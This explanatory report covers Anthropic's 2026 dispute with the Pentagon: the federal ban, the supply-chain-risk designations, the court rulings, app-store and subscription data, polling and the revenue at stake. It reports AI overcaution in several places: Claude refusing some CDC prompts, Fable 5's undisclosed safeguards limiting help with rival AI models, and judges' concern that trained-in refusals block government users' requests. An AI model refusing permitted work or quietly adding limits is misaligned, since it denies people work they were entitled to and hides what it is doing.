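Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who later joined a brief supporting Anthropic, gave the strongest reason not to judge the dispute by the size of the contract. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), Ball wrote that Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to give up their stakes in Anthropic if Hegseth got his way. He called this "attempted corporate murder" and said he could not recommend investing in American AI to anyone.

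Ball's argument depends on who owned Anthropic and who supplied it. In its April court filing, Anthropic named Amazon's cloud business and Google as the only publicly held companies that owned at least 10 percent of its stock. An order barring any commercial activity with Anthropic could therefore have forced Amazon, which sold Claude and supplied the Pentagon, to choose between the military and a company it partly owned. So a dispute over an agreement worth $100 million a year could threaten Anthropic's funding, computing power and one of its main sales channels.

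The danger was real only if the government enforced Hegseth's post as written. At the San Francisco hearing in March, government counsel told Lin that contractors would not lose Pentagon work for using Anthropic on unrelated projects, and she issued her injunction on 26 March. Ball's worst case was therefore a serious possibility for about four weeks. Investors and customers who waited that long had much less reason to leave.

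### Fighting one's own government

David Linthicum, a longtime cloud computing analyst, thought that Anthropic hurt itself most by getting into a battle with the federal government, and that the damage extended to its future valuation and share price (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*).

Linthicum spoke in June, during a second dispute. The Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had taken both offline. He expected the two sides to reconcile within 48 hours and then clash again six weeks later. For an investor, repeated disputes may be worse than one lost contract, since each could interrupt sales of the company's best product.

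His criticism doesn't fit the June dispute well, because Anthropic had not refused a customer's terms. According to media reports that Roytburg cited, the dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way to get information about software vulnerabilities out of Fable and took their findings to the White House. Linthicum also said that anyone who spends trillions building something powerful enough to scare people should expect the government to step in, and that OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model. If he is right, much of the risk comes from selling very capable AI, and a more agreeable company would face it too.

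The earlier fight may still have made officials less patient with Anthropic. Hegseth used the June dispute to boast that his department had kicked the company out "forever" and that every passing day proved him right. But his remarks are evidence of lasting hostility at the Pentagon, whereas the Commerce Department issued the order.

Anthropic's valuation also rose during the disputes. Roytburg put it at nearly $1 trillion in June, up from $380 billion in February. It might have been higher without the disputes, but any loss was small compared with the gain.

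To show that Anthropic hurt itself by refusing in February, a critic would also have to estimate what it would have lost by accepting. The company told Lin's court that dropping the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Some employees and customers had presumably chosen Anthropic because of that purpose and could have left if it had accepted.

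## The case that the dispute helped Anthropic's brand

On 20 February 2026, a week before Trump ordered the federal ban, the branding columnist Rob Walker suggested in Fast Company's *Anthropic is fighting with a big client* (2026) that the dispute with the Pentagon could be good for Anthropic's image. Anthropic had been presenting itself as the thoughtful AI developer, most recently in Super Bowl advertisements aimed at OpenAI, and the Pentagon was now complaining in public that the company was too cautious.

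### Fast Company's account

Fast Company's *This App Just Shot to #1* (2026), published on 4 March, reported that Claude had become the top free app in Apple's store on 28 February and in Google's on 3 March. It credited heavy news coverage of the dispute and "a wave of public support", and said the Super Bowl advertisement might have started the surge. The article quoted nobody by name. Its evidence was the two rankings, a national survey, support from technologists such as Google's Jeff Dean, chalk slogans outside Anthropic's offices and growth figures from Anthropic.

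In *OpenAI just dragged its own brand* (6 March 2026, reposted by QOSHE), Walker attributed Claude's success partly to Anthropic behaving as its advertising had promised, and partly to anger at OpenAI, which had agreed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Walker thought the deal had hurt OpenAI with consumers, and pointed to a jump in the number of people deleting ChatGPT, though the magazine had seen no sign of such harm two days earlier. He also warned that Anthropic's brand "won't mean much without clients".

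### Claude and ChatGPT in the app stores

The deletion figure came from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app downloads and use. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, estimated that American deletions of ChatGPT rose 295 percent on Saturday 28 February from the day before, to almost four times as many. The average over the four days to 3 March, a better guide than a single day, was about three times that of the previous 30 days. Lee did not publish the number of deletions.

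Claude's American downloads rose 37 percent on 27 February and another 51 percent the next day, doubling in two days. On 2 March they passed ChatGPT's for the first time. Claude's lead was mostly on iPhones at first. When Claude reached first place in Apple's American app store, it was fourth on Android, where ChatGPT still led, according to EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*.

ChatGPT lost few users for its size. Its daily users in the United States fell 13 percent on that Saturday, but many people use such tools less at weekends, and Lee put the number only 2 percent below the previous week. On Monday 2 March, ChatGPT's daily users worldwide grew by 3 percent and Claude's by 10 percent. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, and if the same ratio held for daily users, ChatGPT gained about 18 times as many users as Claude that day.

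Anthropic released figures that outsiders could not check. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported the company's statement that more than a million people a day had signed up for Claude that week. A spokesperson told EMARKETER that free users were up more than 60 percent since January and that paid subscribers had more than doubled during the year. *How Anthropic may benefit from its fight with Trump* (Meyersohn and Gold, CNN) cited an estimate by the web-traffic firm Similarweb that Claude's daily users were up more than 140 percent since January.

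| Measure | Change | Compared with | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's rank in Apple's US store | 1st on 28 February | 124th on 28 January | App analytics | Lee |
| Claude's US downloads | Up 37%, then 51%, on 27 and 28 February | Previous day | App analytics | Lee |
| Claude's in-app subscription revenue | Up 28%, then 25%, on the same days | Previous day | App analytics | Lee |
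| Deletions of ChatGPT in the US | Up 295% on 28 February | Previous day | App analytics | Lee |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT | Up 775% on 28 February | Previous day | App analytics | Lee |
| Claude's daily users | Up more than 140% by mid-March | January | App analytics | Meyersohn and Gold |
| New Claude sign-ups | Over 1 million a day in early March | No baseline given | Company statement | O'Brien and Toropin |
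| Claude's free users | Up more than 60% by early March | January | Company statement | EMARKETER |
| Claude's paid subscribers | More than doubled by early March | Start of 2026 | Company statement | EMARKETER |

The ban's apparent effect on Claude's app ranking depends heavily on the baseline. Claude climbed from 124th place to first, but Anthropic's spokesperson said that it was 42nd on 8 February and had been in the top ten nearly every day since. On that account, the ban moved an already popular app up by a few places. According to Lee, Claude climbed more than 20 places after 22 February, which fits the company's account only if that day was one of the exceptions or the two were using different charts. On either account, much of the climb from 124th place came before the ban.

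### What else was drawing people to Claude

The Super Bowl was on 8 February, the day of that 42nd-place ranking. Anthropic's advertisement mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT, and the company reported a significant increase in sign-ups after the game. In The Washington Post's *Anthropic’s fight with the Pentagon made Claude hugely popular*, the start-up investor and political strategist Bradley Tusk said that growing buzz about Anthropic and the perception that it had taken a principled stand added up to a run of success. He thought a company seen in a positive light "at least for a while" can "ride that wave".

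Card payment records also show growth before the ban. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* described an analysis by Indagari, which studies the card transactions of about 28 million American consumers. New subscriptions rose fastest from late January through February, and EMARKETER named product launches and viral marketing as causes alongside the dispute. Consumer Edge, which also tracks card spending, placed the turning point earlier, around the end of 2025, according to The New Consumer's *Focus on AI* (2026).

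Anthropic also made it easier to switch to Claude. On 2 March it gave free users a memory feature, which lets Claude remember earlier conversations, and simplified importing what rival chatbots had stored about them. According to DesignRush's *Anthropic's Pentagon Contract Fallout*, this removed the most practical reason for staying with ChatGPT. The change came too late to explain the jump in downloads on 27 and 28 February, but it may account for some of the million daily sign-ups later that week.

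The 37 percent jump on Friday 27 February is the best evidence that the refusal attracted people. Amodei had rejected the Pentagon's demand the evening before, and OpenAI did not announce its agreement until late on Friday night, so anger at OpenAI can explain little of the rise. On Saturday, the effects of the refusal and of anger at OpenAI cannot be separated. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, also rose, by 9 percent against a daily average of 2 percent. Some people were probably leaving ChatGPT for any alternative, or trying chatbots because they were in the news.

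The refusal and its aftermath probably caused most of the jump in downloads at the end of February. They cannot have caused the growth in January and early February, which is also counted in Anthropic's claim that subscriptions doubled.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

A campaign called QuitGPT was already urging people to leave ChatGPT before the Pentagon deal. It began after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund supporting Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported 17,000 pledges at that stage. The campaigners also objected that ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, was using a ChatGPT-powered tool. After 27 February they added the Pentagon deal to their complaints and, in a statement quoted by Euronews (2026), contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic.

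The campaign's count then grew to 2.5 million in early March and four million by June. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reported that the 2.5 million included people who had only promised to stop using the app or shared a post about the boycott. The four million figure was based on "website signatures, share counts on social media, and credible app usage data", according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, so one person could easily be counted several times.

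QuitGPT also claimed that 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions. If that were true and all of them had moved to Claude's $20-a-month plan, Anthropic would have gained $360 million a year. That generous upper limit is less than 3 percent of its February run rate. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* describes its writer making this switch, but compares it to "writing a cranky letter to the CEO" and doubts that it would hurt OpenAI.

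### What the public thought

The survey cited in Fast Company's March article appears to be one Morning Consult conducted for ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington. The magazine wrote that more than half of Americans believed the government had gone too far. ITIF reported that only 47 percent of adults called penalising Anthropic government overreach, while 29 percent thought it necessary for national security. Morning Consult ran the survey on 25 February, two days before the ban, so respondents were judging a threatened penalty.

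Opinion split by party, though less sharply than on many issues involving Trump. Among people who knew of the dispute, 57 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans saw overreach, while 44 percent of Republicans thought a penalty was necessary. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) also noted that 56 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the issue.

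Polls taken after the designation found support for Anthropic's position. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, a survey of 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March, found that nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. The advocacy group Demand Progress surveyed likely voters at about the same time, and 53 percent opposed letting the government compel AI companies to give the military unrestricted access. Two-thirds of voters, including 52 percent of Republicans, did not want the government to force companies to allow unrestricted analysis of Americans' personal data. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned against the designation, found that about three-quarters of adults favoured limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

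These answers show that Anthropic had chosen a popular position. They are weak evidence about sales, because a voter can agree with Anthropic about surveillance without paying for a chatbot.

Some conservatives thought Anthropic's refusal was a bid for publicity. The Washington Examiner's *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* argued that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, so a contract limited to lawful uses gave Anthropic the protection it said it wanted. Amodei had already answered this by pointing to the data that agencies can lawfully buy. Whatever Anthropic's motives, the app rankings suggest that the refusal brought it publicity.

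Anthropic's most impressive result came on 19 May, when Axios (2026) published its annual ranking of corporate reputations with The Harris Poll. Anthropic ranked 15th of the 100 most visible companies in America, and OpenAI ranked 68th. Republicans and Democrats rated Anthropic within one point of each other, even though Trump had called it a "Radical Left AI company". OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a one-point gap in 2024. Small gaps were typical of the best-regarded companies that year, averaging 2.3 points among the top ten (Axios, 2026).

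The survey dates do not support treating Anthropic's 15th place as a reward for its refusal. According to The Harris Poll, people rated the companies between 13 February and 3 March, so only the last five of those 19 days fell on or after the day of the ban. Anthropic was new to the ranking in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), so there is no earlier score to compare. Harris had also chosen the 100 companies from a survey in December, so Anthropic was already well known before the dispute became public. Respondents rated only companies they were familiar with, and those who rated Anthropic probably included many people who already used Claude.

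### Whether the surge lasted

Some weeks later, Quartz wrote that Claude had "briefly" led Apple's downloads, though the article also called the affair "a coming-out party" for Anthropic.

Paying customers are a better test than chart positions. By 25 June, the number of consumers paying for Claude and the revenue from them were both up about 75 percent since January and rising steadily, according to Indagari card data reported in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). So there was no sign of the new subscribers leaving in large numbers. The 75 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that subscriptions had already more than doubled by March. EMARKETER attributed that claim to Indagari's report, but it matches what Anthropic's spokesperson was saying at the time. The two calculations may also have started from different dates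 in January or covered different countries.

In May, Claude still had only a fraction of ChatGPT's paying users in the United States, although The New Consumer found that they spent far more per person than ChatGPT's did, by a widening margin. This suggests that heavy users, perhaps programmers, mattered more to Claude's consumer income than people who had signed up in protest.

By summer Anthropic was also losing goodwill for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon. In June it apologised for safeguards in its new model, Fable 5, that limited help with developing rival AI models without telling users. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Fortune, 2026). The technology writer Siegler agreed with a post arguing that feeling about Anthropic was "shifting, fast", partly because of its own mistakes and partly because it was no longer the underdog.

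In March, engineers at Google and OpenAI backed Anthropic in court. But in July, Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign an open letter, led by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, against restrictions on AI models that anyone can download. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as alone in defending a business model that Google and OpenAI shared. Any measure of Anthropic's reputation taken after June therefore reflects these disputes as well as the one with the Pentagon.

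### What a million sign-ups are worth

Most people who use a chatbot pay nothing. Willison writes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February but only 50 million paying consumers, or 5.6 percent.

If a million people signed up for Claude on each of seven days, and the same 5.6 percent went on to pay $20 a month, Anthropic would gain 392,000 subscribers and about $94 million a year. That is almost as much as the Pentagon agreement could have paid in a year, but less than 5 percent of $2 billion, the low end of Rao's estimate of the loss. Making up $2 billion would take more than eight million new subscribers who stayed for a full year. The real gain from one week was probably smaller than $94 million, because people who install an app out of curiosity or solidarity may not keep using it, and Anthropic has to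 pay for the computing behind every free conversation.

A good public reputation could still help a company that sells mainly to businesses, because employees who like Claude at home may ask for it at work. Meyersohn and Gold cited Ramp, a corporate card and payments company, which found that Anthropic was winning about 70 percent of contests with OpenAI among businesses buying AI for the first time. They gave no figure from before the dispute, so it is unclear whether the refusal contributed.

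Recruitment is the other likely benefit. Alison Taylor, who studies corporate strategy at New York University, told Meyersohn and Gold there was "a decent chance" that Anthropic would come out "looking better than anybody else". They compared Anthropic with WilmerHale, one of four law firms that sued over Trump's orders against them, which then received a surge of applicants from firms that had made deals with Trump. The comparison is plausible, but there was little evidence about Anthropic itself. Its high rates of staff retention and accepted job offers dated from the previous July, and the best-known recruit in the article, Zoe Hitzig, had left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT.

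Businesses also had reasons to react in the opposite way from consumers. A person who admires Anthropic can install or delete Claude in a minute, but a company that builds its software around Claude has to worry about whether another dispute will interrupt the service or anger its own government customers. Fast Company, which had described the gain to Anthropic's brand, also made this argument in *The Pentagon-Anthropic clash is a warning for every enterprise AI buyer*. Quartz wrote that companies with federal business might have to prove they did not use Claude, and that the effect could spread to cloud partnerships and investment.

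Some of this was already happening while Claude led the app charts. Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence contractor, said publicly that it would follow the government's direction and look to other suppliers of language models. O'Brien and Toropin reported this in the same article as the million daily sign-ups. Meanwhile, Paul Smith was collecting examples of frightened customers for the court.

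## Which business with Anthropic the government actually prohibited

Companies that used Claude in March 2026 had to consider four government measures against Anthropic. These differed in whom they applied to and how much business they prohibited, so any estimate of Anthropic's losses depends on which ones its customers had to obey. The broadest would have required every business that sold anything to the American military to stop dealing with Anthropic. By December only one measure was still in force, and it covers work for the Pentagon.

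| Measure | Whom it binds | What it bars | Where to challenge it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ban, 27 February | All federal agencies | Any use of Anthropic's technology, with up to six months to phase it out | Federal district court, by suing the agencies | Blocked since 26 March |
| Hegseth directive, 27 February | All contractors, suppliers and partners of the military | Any commercial activity with Anthropic | Federal district court | Blocked since 26 March, ruled unlawful on 27 August |
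| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic's products in national security systems | The Pentagon within 30 days, or federal district court | Blocked since 26 March, ruled unlawful on 27 August |
| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic's products in Pentagon purchases of information technology | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | In force |

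### The two posts of 27 February

Trump addressed his order to federal agencies and wrote that the government would not do business with Anthropic again. Some agencies extended the order to companies working for them. Judge Lin's August ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted a State Department instruction to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude. A company with no Pentagon contract could therefore lose the use of Claude on a federal project.

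Hegseth addressed private companies, and his terms "contractor, supplier, or partner" and "any commercial activity" have no obvious limit. A bakery that delivers bread to an army base is a supplier. Renting computers to Anthropic and buying a Claude subscription are both commercial activity. Hegseth named no law that gave him this power, and the government's lawyers later conceded that there was none.

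The post could still do harm. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its contractors, so officials could have enforced the directive "by quietly declining" to give future work to companies that ignored it. A company that lost a contract this way would have had trouble proving why.

### What the two designations cover

The statutes behind the two designations are much narrower. Congress passed what became Section 3252 because it worried that a global technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The section lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used in intelligence, in commanding troops or inside weapons. The rules do not cover equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to a contract. Lin found nothing in the law that let Hegseth exclude a company from work for other agencies, or make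 all defence contractors stop dealing with it.

Section 4713 covers more of what the Pentagon buys. According to *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown's 10 March alert for government contractors, the section applies to information technology generally, including software and services with other technology embedded in them. It also applies to the processing of controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret government material. Contractors must pass the same terms on to their subcontractors and check a government website for new exclusion orders at least every three months. They must also report any excluded product they find within three business days, and explain within ten how they will deal with it. They can ask for waivers for individual programmes.

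The heads of other agencies can use Section 4713 too, but the Pentagon's notice to Anthropic applied only to the Pentagon's own purchases.

Anthropic had to go to two courts because Congress set different routes for challenging the two designations. A supplier excluded under Section 4713 can petition only the D.C. Circuit. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic could use the general law that lets district courts set aside unlawful agency decisions. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, noted that Section 3252 bars court review when the government restricts disclosure of its decision, but argued that Anthropic had several ways to overcome this possible obstacle. The government eventually filed its whole record publicly.

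### The narrow reading and the lawyers' advice

On 5 March, the day after Anthropic received the Pentagon's letter, Amodei publicly interpreted the designation narrowly. He said it applied to a customer's use of Claude only when that use was a direct part of a Pentagon contract.

Mayer Brown agreed that the contract terms behind the Section 3252 designation did not stop a contractor from doing business with Anthropic or from using its products outside defence work. The firm added that the Pentagon did not claim its letter covered commercial contracts.

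Their practical advice was more cautious. They told contractors to list every use of Claude connected with government work, look for alternatives, and expect questions from customers even on contracts that the designation did not cover. They also warned that a contractor who kept using Claude on a covered contract might be in breach even if no official had told it to stop. But they wanted clients to consult a lawyer before taking steps that would be hard to reverse if a court blocked the designation. A company that followed this advice would have kept Claude in its civilian business but would have had to search for it everywhere else in the company.

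The alerts that Krishna Rao described to the court were less reassuring. Some suggested that Pentagon contractors reconsider their relationship with Anthropic altogether. Lawyers who expected the Pentagon to act on Hegseth's post had reason to say so, whether or not they thought it was legal.

### Judge Lin's injunction and judgment

Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March suspended the federal ban, the Hegseth directive and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. It restored the situation before Trump's post, so agencies could use Claude again but did not have to. On 3 April the General Services Administration restored Anthropic's models to its chat service and to the catalogue that other agencies buy from, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

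By April, after the injunction and the government's concession that contractors could use Claude for unrelated work, lawyers were giving clients much firmer answers. The JD Supra alert *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* told companies that Hegseth's statement had "no legal effect" and that they could deal with Anthropic and still work for the military. Claude remained off limits on the Pentagon contracts that Section 4713 covered because, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, Lin had ruled only on the other three measures.

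In her judgment of 27 August, Lin called the Hegseth directive a "secondary boycott", in which a customer stops buying from a company and also pressures others to stop. Government lawyers asked her to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he had no authority to order it. Lin refused because Hegseth, as head of the department, had announced the rule in unqualified terms with immediate effect, and nobody had withdrawn it. She added that if courts ignored an order because the official had no power to issue it, they could never review officials who exceeded their powers.

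She also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read this to mean covert acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The Pentagon had also broken the law's procedural rules. Its notices to Congress did not discuss any milder measures it had considered. The regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Michael's four-page memorandum was dated 2 March, the first business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

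The government also changed its account of the danger during the case. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation, although the company had no access to a model already in use. A week later he wrote only about the risk in future versions of Claude.

Lin cancelled the directive and the Section 3252 designation rather than send them back to the Pentagon for correction, because their faults went beyond procedure. She added a permanent injunction because cancelling the two measures would not stop agencies from carrying out Trump's order or prevent new retaliation. She denied the government's request for a seven-day delay.

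The judgment does not fully protect Anthropic's sales to the government. Agencies can still lawfully end their contracts with the company. The court dismissed the claims against four bodies that had done nothing to carry out the ban, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board. The injunction also excludes anything the Federal Housing Finance Agency does as conservator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, because Anthropic never answered the government's objection on that point.

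Lin ruled against the ban because it punished speech and because the government gave Anthropic no chance to respond first. Anthropic also argued, but only in passing, that a president lacks the power to stop agencies from using a product, and it lost on that point. A new order with a credible security reason and proper notice might survive.

### The appeals court's decision on Section 4713

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its systems, by its staff or by contractors, posed a security risk.

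Katsas first noted that Anthropic trains limits into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also cited a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad. He concluded that this had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform "as needed and intended".

This reasoning does not depend on Anthropic having remote control over the model, because a buyer can worry about whether software will work as intended even if nobody has changed it since delivery. Bloomberg Government reported that at the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted.

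Lin had examined what seem to be the same episodes and found little substance in them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation came from an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use in question.

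Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. Section 4713 normally requires notice before an exclusion, but it lets an agency head act first if there is an urgent national security need. Katsas thought the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to object. Anthropic asked for reconsideration and had received the Pentagon's answer by 4 June, according to the D.C. Circuit docket. The court later handled Anthropic's second petition together with its first.

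Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented. She argued that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. If she is right, Congress had not given Hegseth this power over a supplier like Anthropic, regardless of how much deference the judges owed him on security.

### Why both rulings can stand

Anthropic won on one designation and lost on the other largely because Congress wrote two different definitions. The appeals court majority held that Section 3252 requires a bad motive and that Section 4713 does not.

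Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Section 4713 uses "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". A supplier that trains a model to refuse certain tasks, for reasons it has announced, is hard to describe as an adversary subverting a system, but it can more easily count as a person manipulating how a product works. On the majority's reading, a well-meant refusal during an operation may be as much of a risk as a hostile one.

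The weak point of this reading is that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. Courts often interpret a general phrase by the specific words before it, and on that approach Section 4713 would also be about hostile acts. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

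The difference in wording does not fully reconcile the rulings, because both courts had to decide why the Pentagon acted and they gave different answers. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking, while Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term. They may have differed partly because Lin was judging the measures together, including two posts full of insults, while Katsas was judging only an exclusion from Pentagon purchases.

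They also differed on notice. Lin relied on a ruling that the D.C. Circuit itself had issued nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, a company the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. That ruling required the government to hear from a company before labelling it this way, unless the government could show particular urgency.

The D.C. Circuit's decision does not overturn Lin's judgment, because appeals from her court go to the Ninth Circuit. The government appealed her March injunction there on 2 April without asking for an emergency suspension, and both sides then agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. The two outcomes are compatible in practice, since contractors may deal with Anthropic but may not use its products in the Pentagon work that Section 4713 covers. Anthropic's victory over the Section 3252 designation therefore gained it little on Pentagon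 contracts, where the surviving designation has much the same effect.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In the petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic objected that the ruling gave Hegseth and other officials "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with Lin's.

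Technology companies other than Anthropic had reason to worry about the ruling. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened what could count as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain. CCIA had backed Anthropic in the case, but its concern follows from the majority's reasoning. Many software suppliers restrict how customers may use their products. If such a restriction can be a security risk even without ill will, an agency head could exclude many of these suppliers.

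The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, and courts reject most such petitions. Even if the court grants this one, the designation would stay in force during the rehearing unless the judges also suspended it, which the original panel refused to do in April.

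### One manufacturer on three dates

Suppose a manufacturer sells $950 million worth of industrial pumps a year to factories and water utilities. It also has one Pentagon contract, worth $50 million a year, to supply pumps with control software for Navy ships. It pays Anthropic $1 million a year, including $50,000 for work on the Navy contract.

| What the company uses Claude for | Early March | End of September | Early December |
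|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the control software for the Navy's pumps | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Working with the Navy's sensitive drawings | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Payroll and email for the whole company | Barred by Hegseth's post but not by the statutes | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Designing civilian pumps and answering civilian customers | Barred by Hegseth's post but not by the statutes | Allowed | Allowed |

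In early March the contractor's lawyers could tell it that Hegseth had no authority over its civilian business, but they could not promise that the Navy would renew its contract if it relied on their advice. Obeying the post would have cost Anthropic the full $1 million, while obeying only the statutes would have cost it $50,000. Rao's estimate of billions in lost revenue assumed that many customers would obey the post.

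After Lin blocked the directive on 26 March, the company could use Claude for civilian pumps without violating any order in force. By the end of September it was also protected by her final judgment. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic did not change the company's position, because the Section 4713 designation had applied to its Navy work all along. That position is the same in December. The company can ask the Pentagon for a waiver on the Navy contract, and a successful rehearing might eventually allow it to use Claude for that work too.

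Payroll and email are harder to classify. Section 4713's contract terms cover products used "during contract performance", and the company uses the same payroll system for the people who build the Navy's pumps. A cautious company would ask its Pentagon contracting officer whether the terms cover these uses. It would also need records showing which employees had used Claude on the Navy job. If its engineers moved freely between Navy and civilian projects, dropping Claude for all of the engineers might be cheaper.

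## How much federal revenue Anthropic lost

The federal ban applied most directly to the government's own purchases of Claude, which brought in very little money in February 2026. Anthropic had not yet won most of the federal business it stood to lose. When the Pentagon signed its $200 million agreement with Anthropic, it firmly committed only 1 percent of that sum, and civilian agencies could get Claude for a dollar.

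### The $200 million agreement

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement under which Anthropic would look for military uses of AI and build working prototypes fine-tuned on the Pentagon's data. Anthropic was one of four American AI companies that received agreements of up to $200 million each that month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

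The $200 million was the most the Pentagon could spend under the agreement, and Anthropic would earn revenue only from work that the Pentagon ordered and paid for. The award record, HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*, shows that the Pentagon obligated (legally committed) $1,999,998 at signing. Google got the same maximum and the same first sum, according to EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025), so the small amount was not a sign of doubts about Anthropic.

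The Pentagon obligated $2 million at signing, equal to about 75 minutes of revenue at Anthropic's February run rate. It may have committed more in the six months after August 2025, when HigherGov last updated its record. Even the full $200 million would have averaged $100 million a year, about 0.7 percent of the February run rate. *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, an analysis by the market research firm TBR, gives 1.4 percent because it compares the whole two-year ceiling with one year of revenue.

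The agreement was worth more as a way into larger contracts. If a company wins a prototype award through competition and successfully completes the project, federal law lets the Pentagon give it a production contract without a new competition. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Pentagon Talks Snag on AI Surveillance, Weapons* (2026), the two sides were still discussing an extension in mid-February, but Anthropic's two limits were holding up the talks.

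*Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* (Curry, 2026) reported on 19 March that the Pentagon had terminated the agreement. A case summary published with the D.C. Circuit docket also states that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. But government lawyers later opposed a permanent injunction by arguing that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. Judge Lin replied in August that Anthropic still had them only because her March injunction had restored the earlier situation.

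The Pentagon may have cancelled the agreement and then reinstated it, or it may have stopped ordering work. The financial result is much the same either way, because the Pentagon never had to spend the rest of the $200 million.

### Claude for a dollar

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) made a separate agreement covering all three branches of government. GSA (2025) announced that each participating agency could use Claude for up to a year for $1, including technical help from Anthropic.

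The offer was effectively a free trial. Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*, a reseller's page for the offer, listed an end date of 10 August 2026 and only Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models for the government version. An agency that relied on Claude by then would have to start paying, and might also want the more powerful models.

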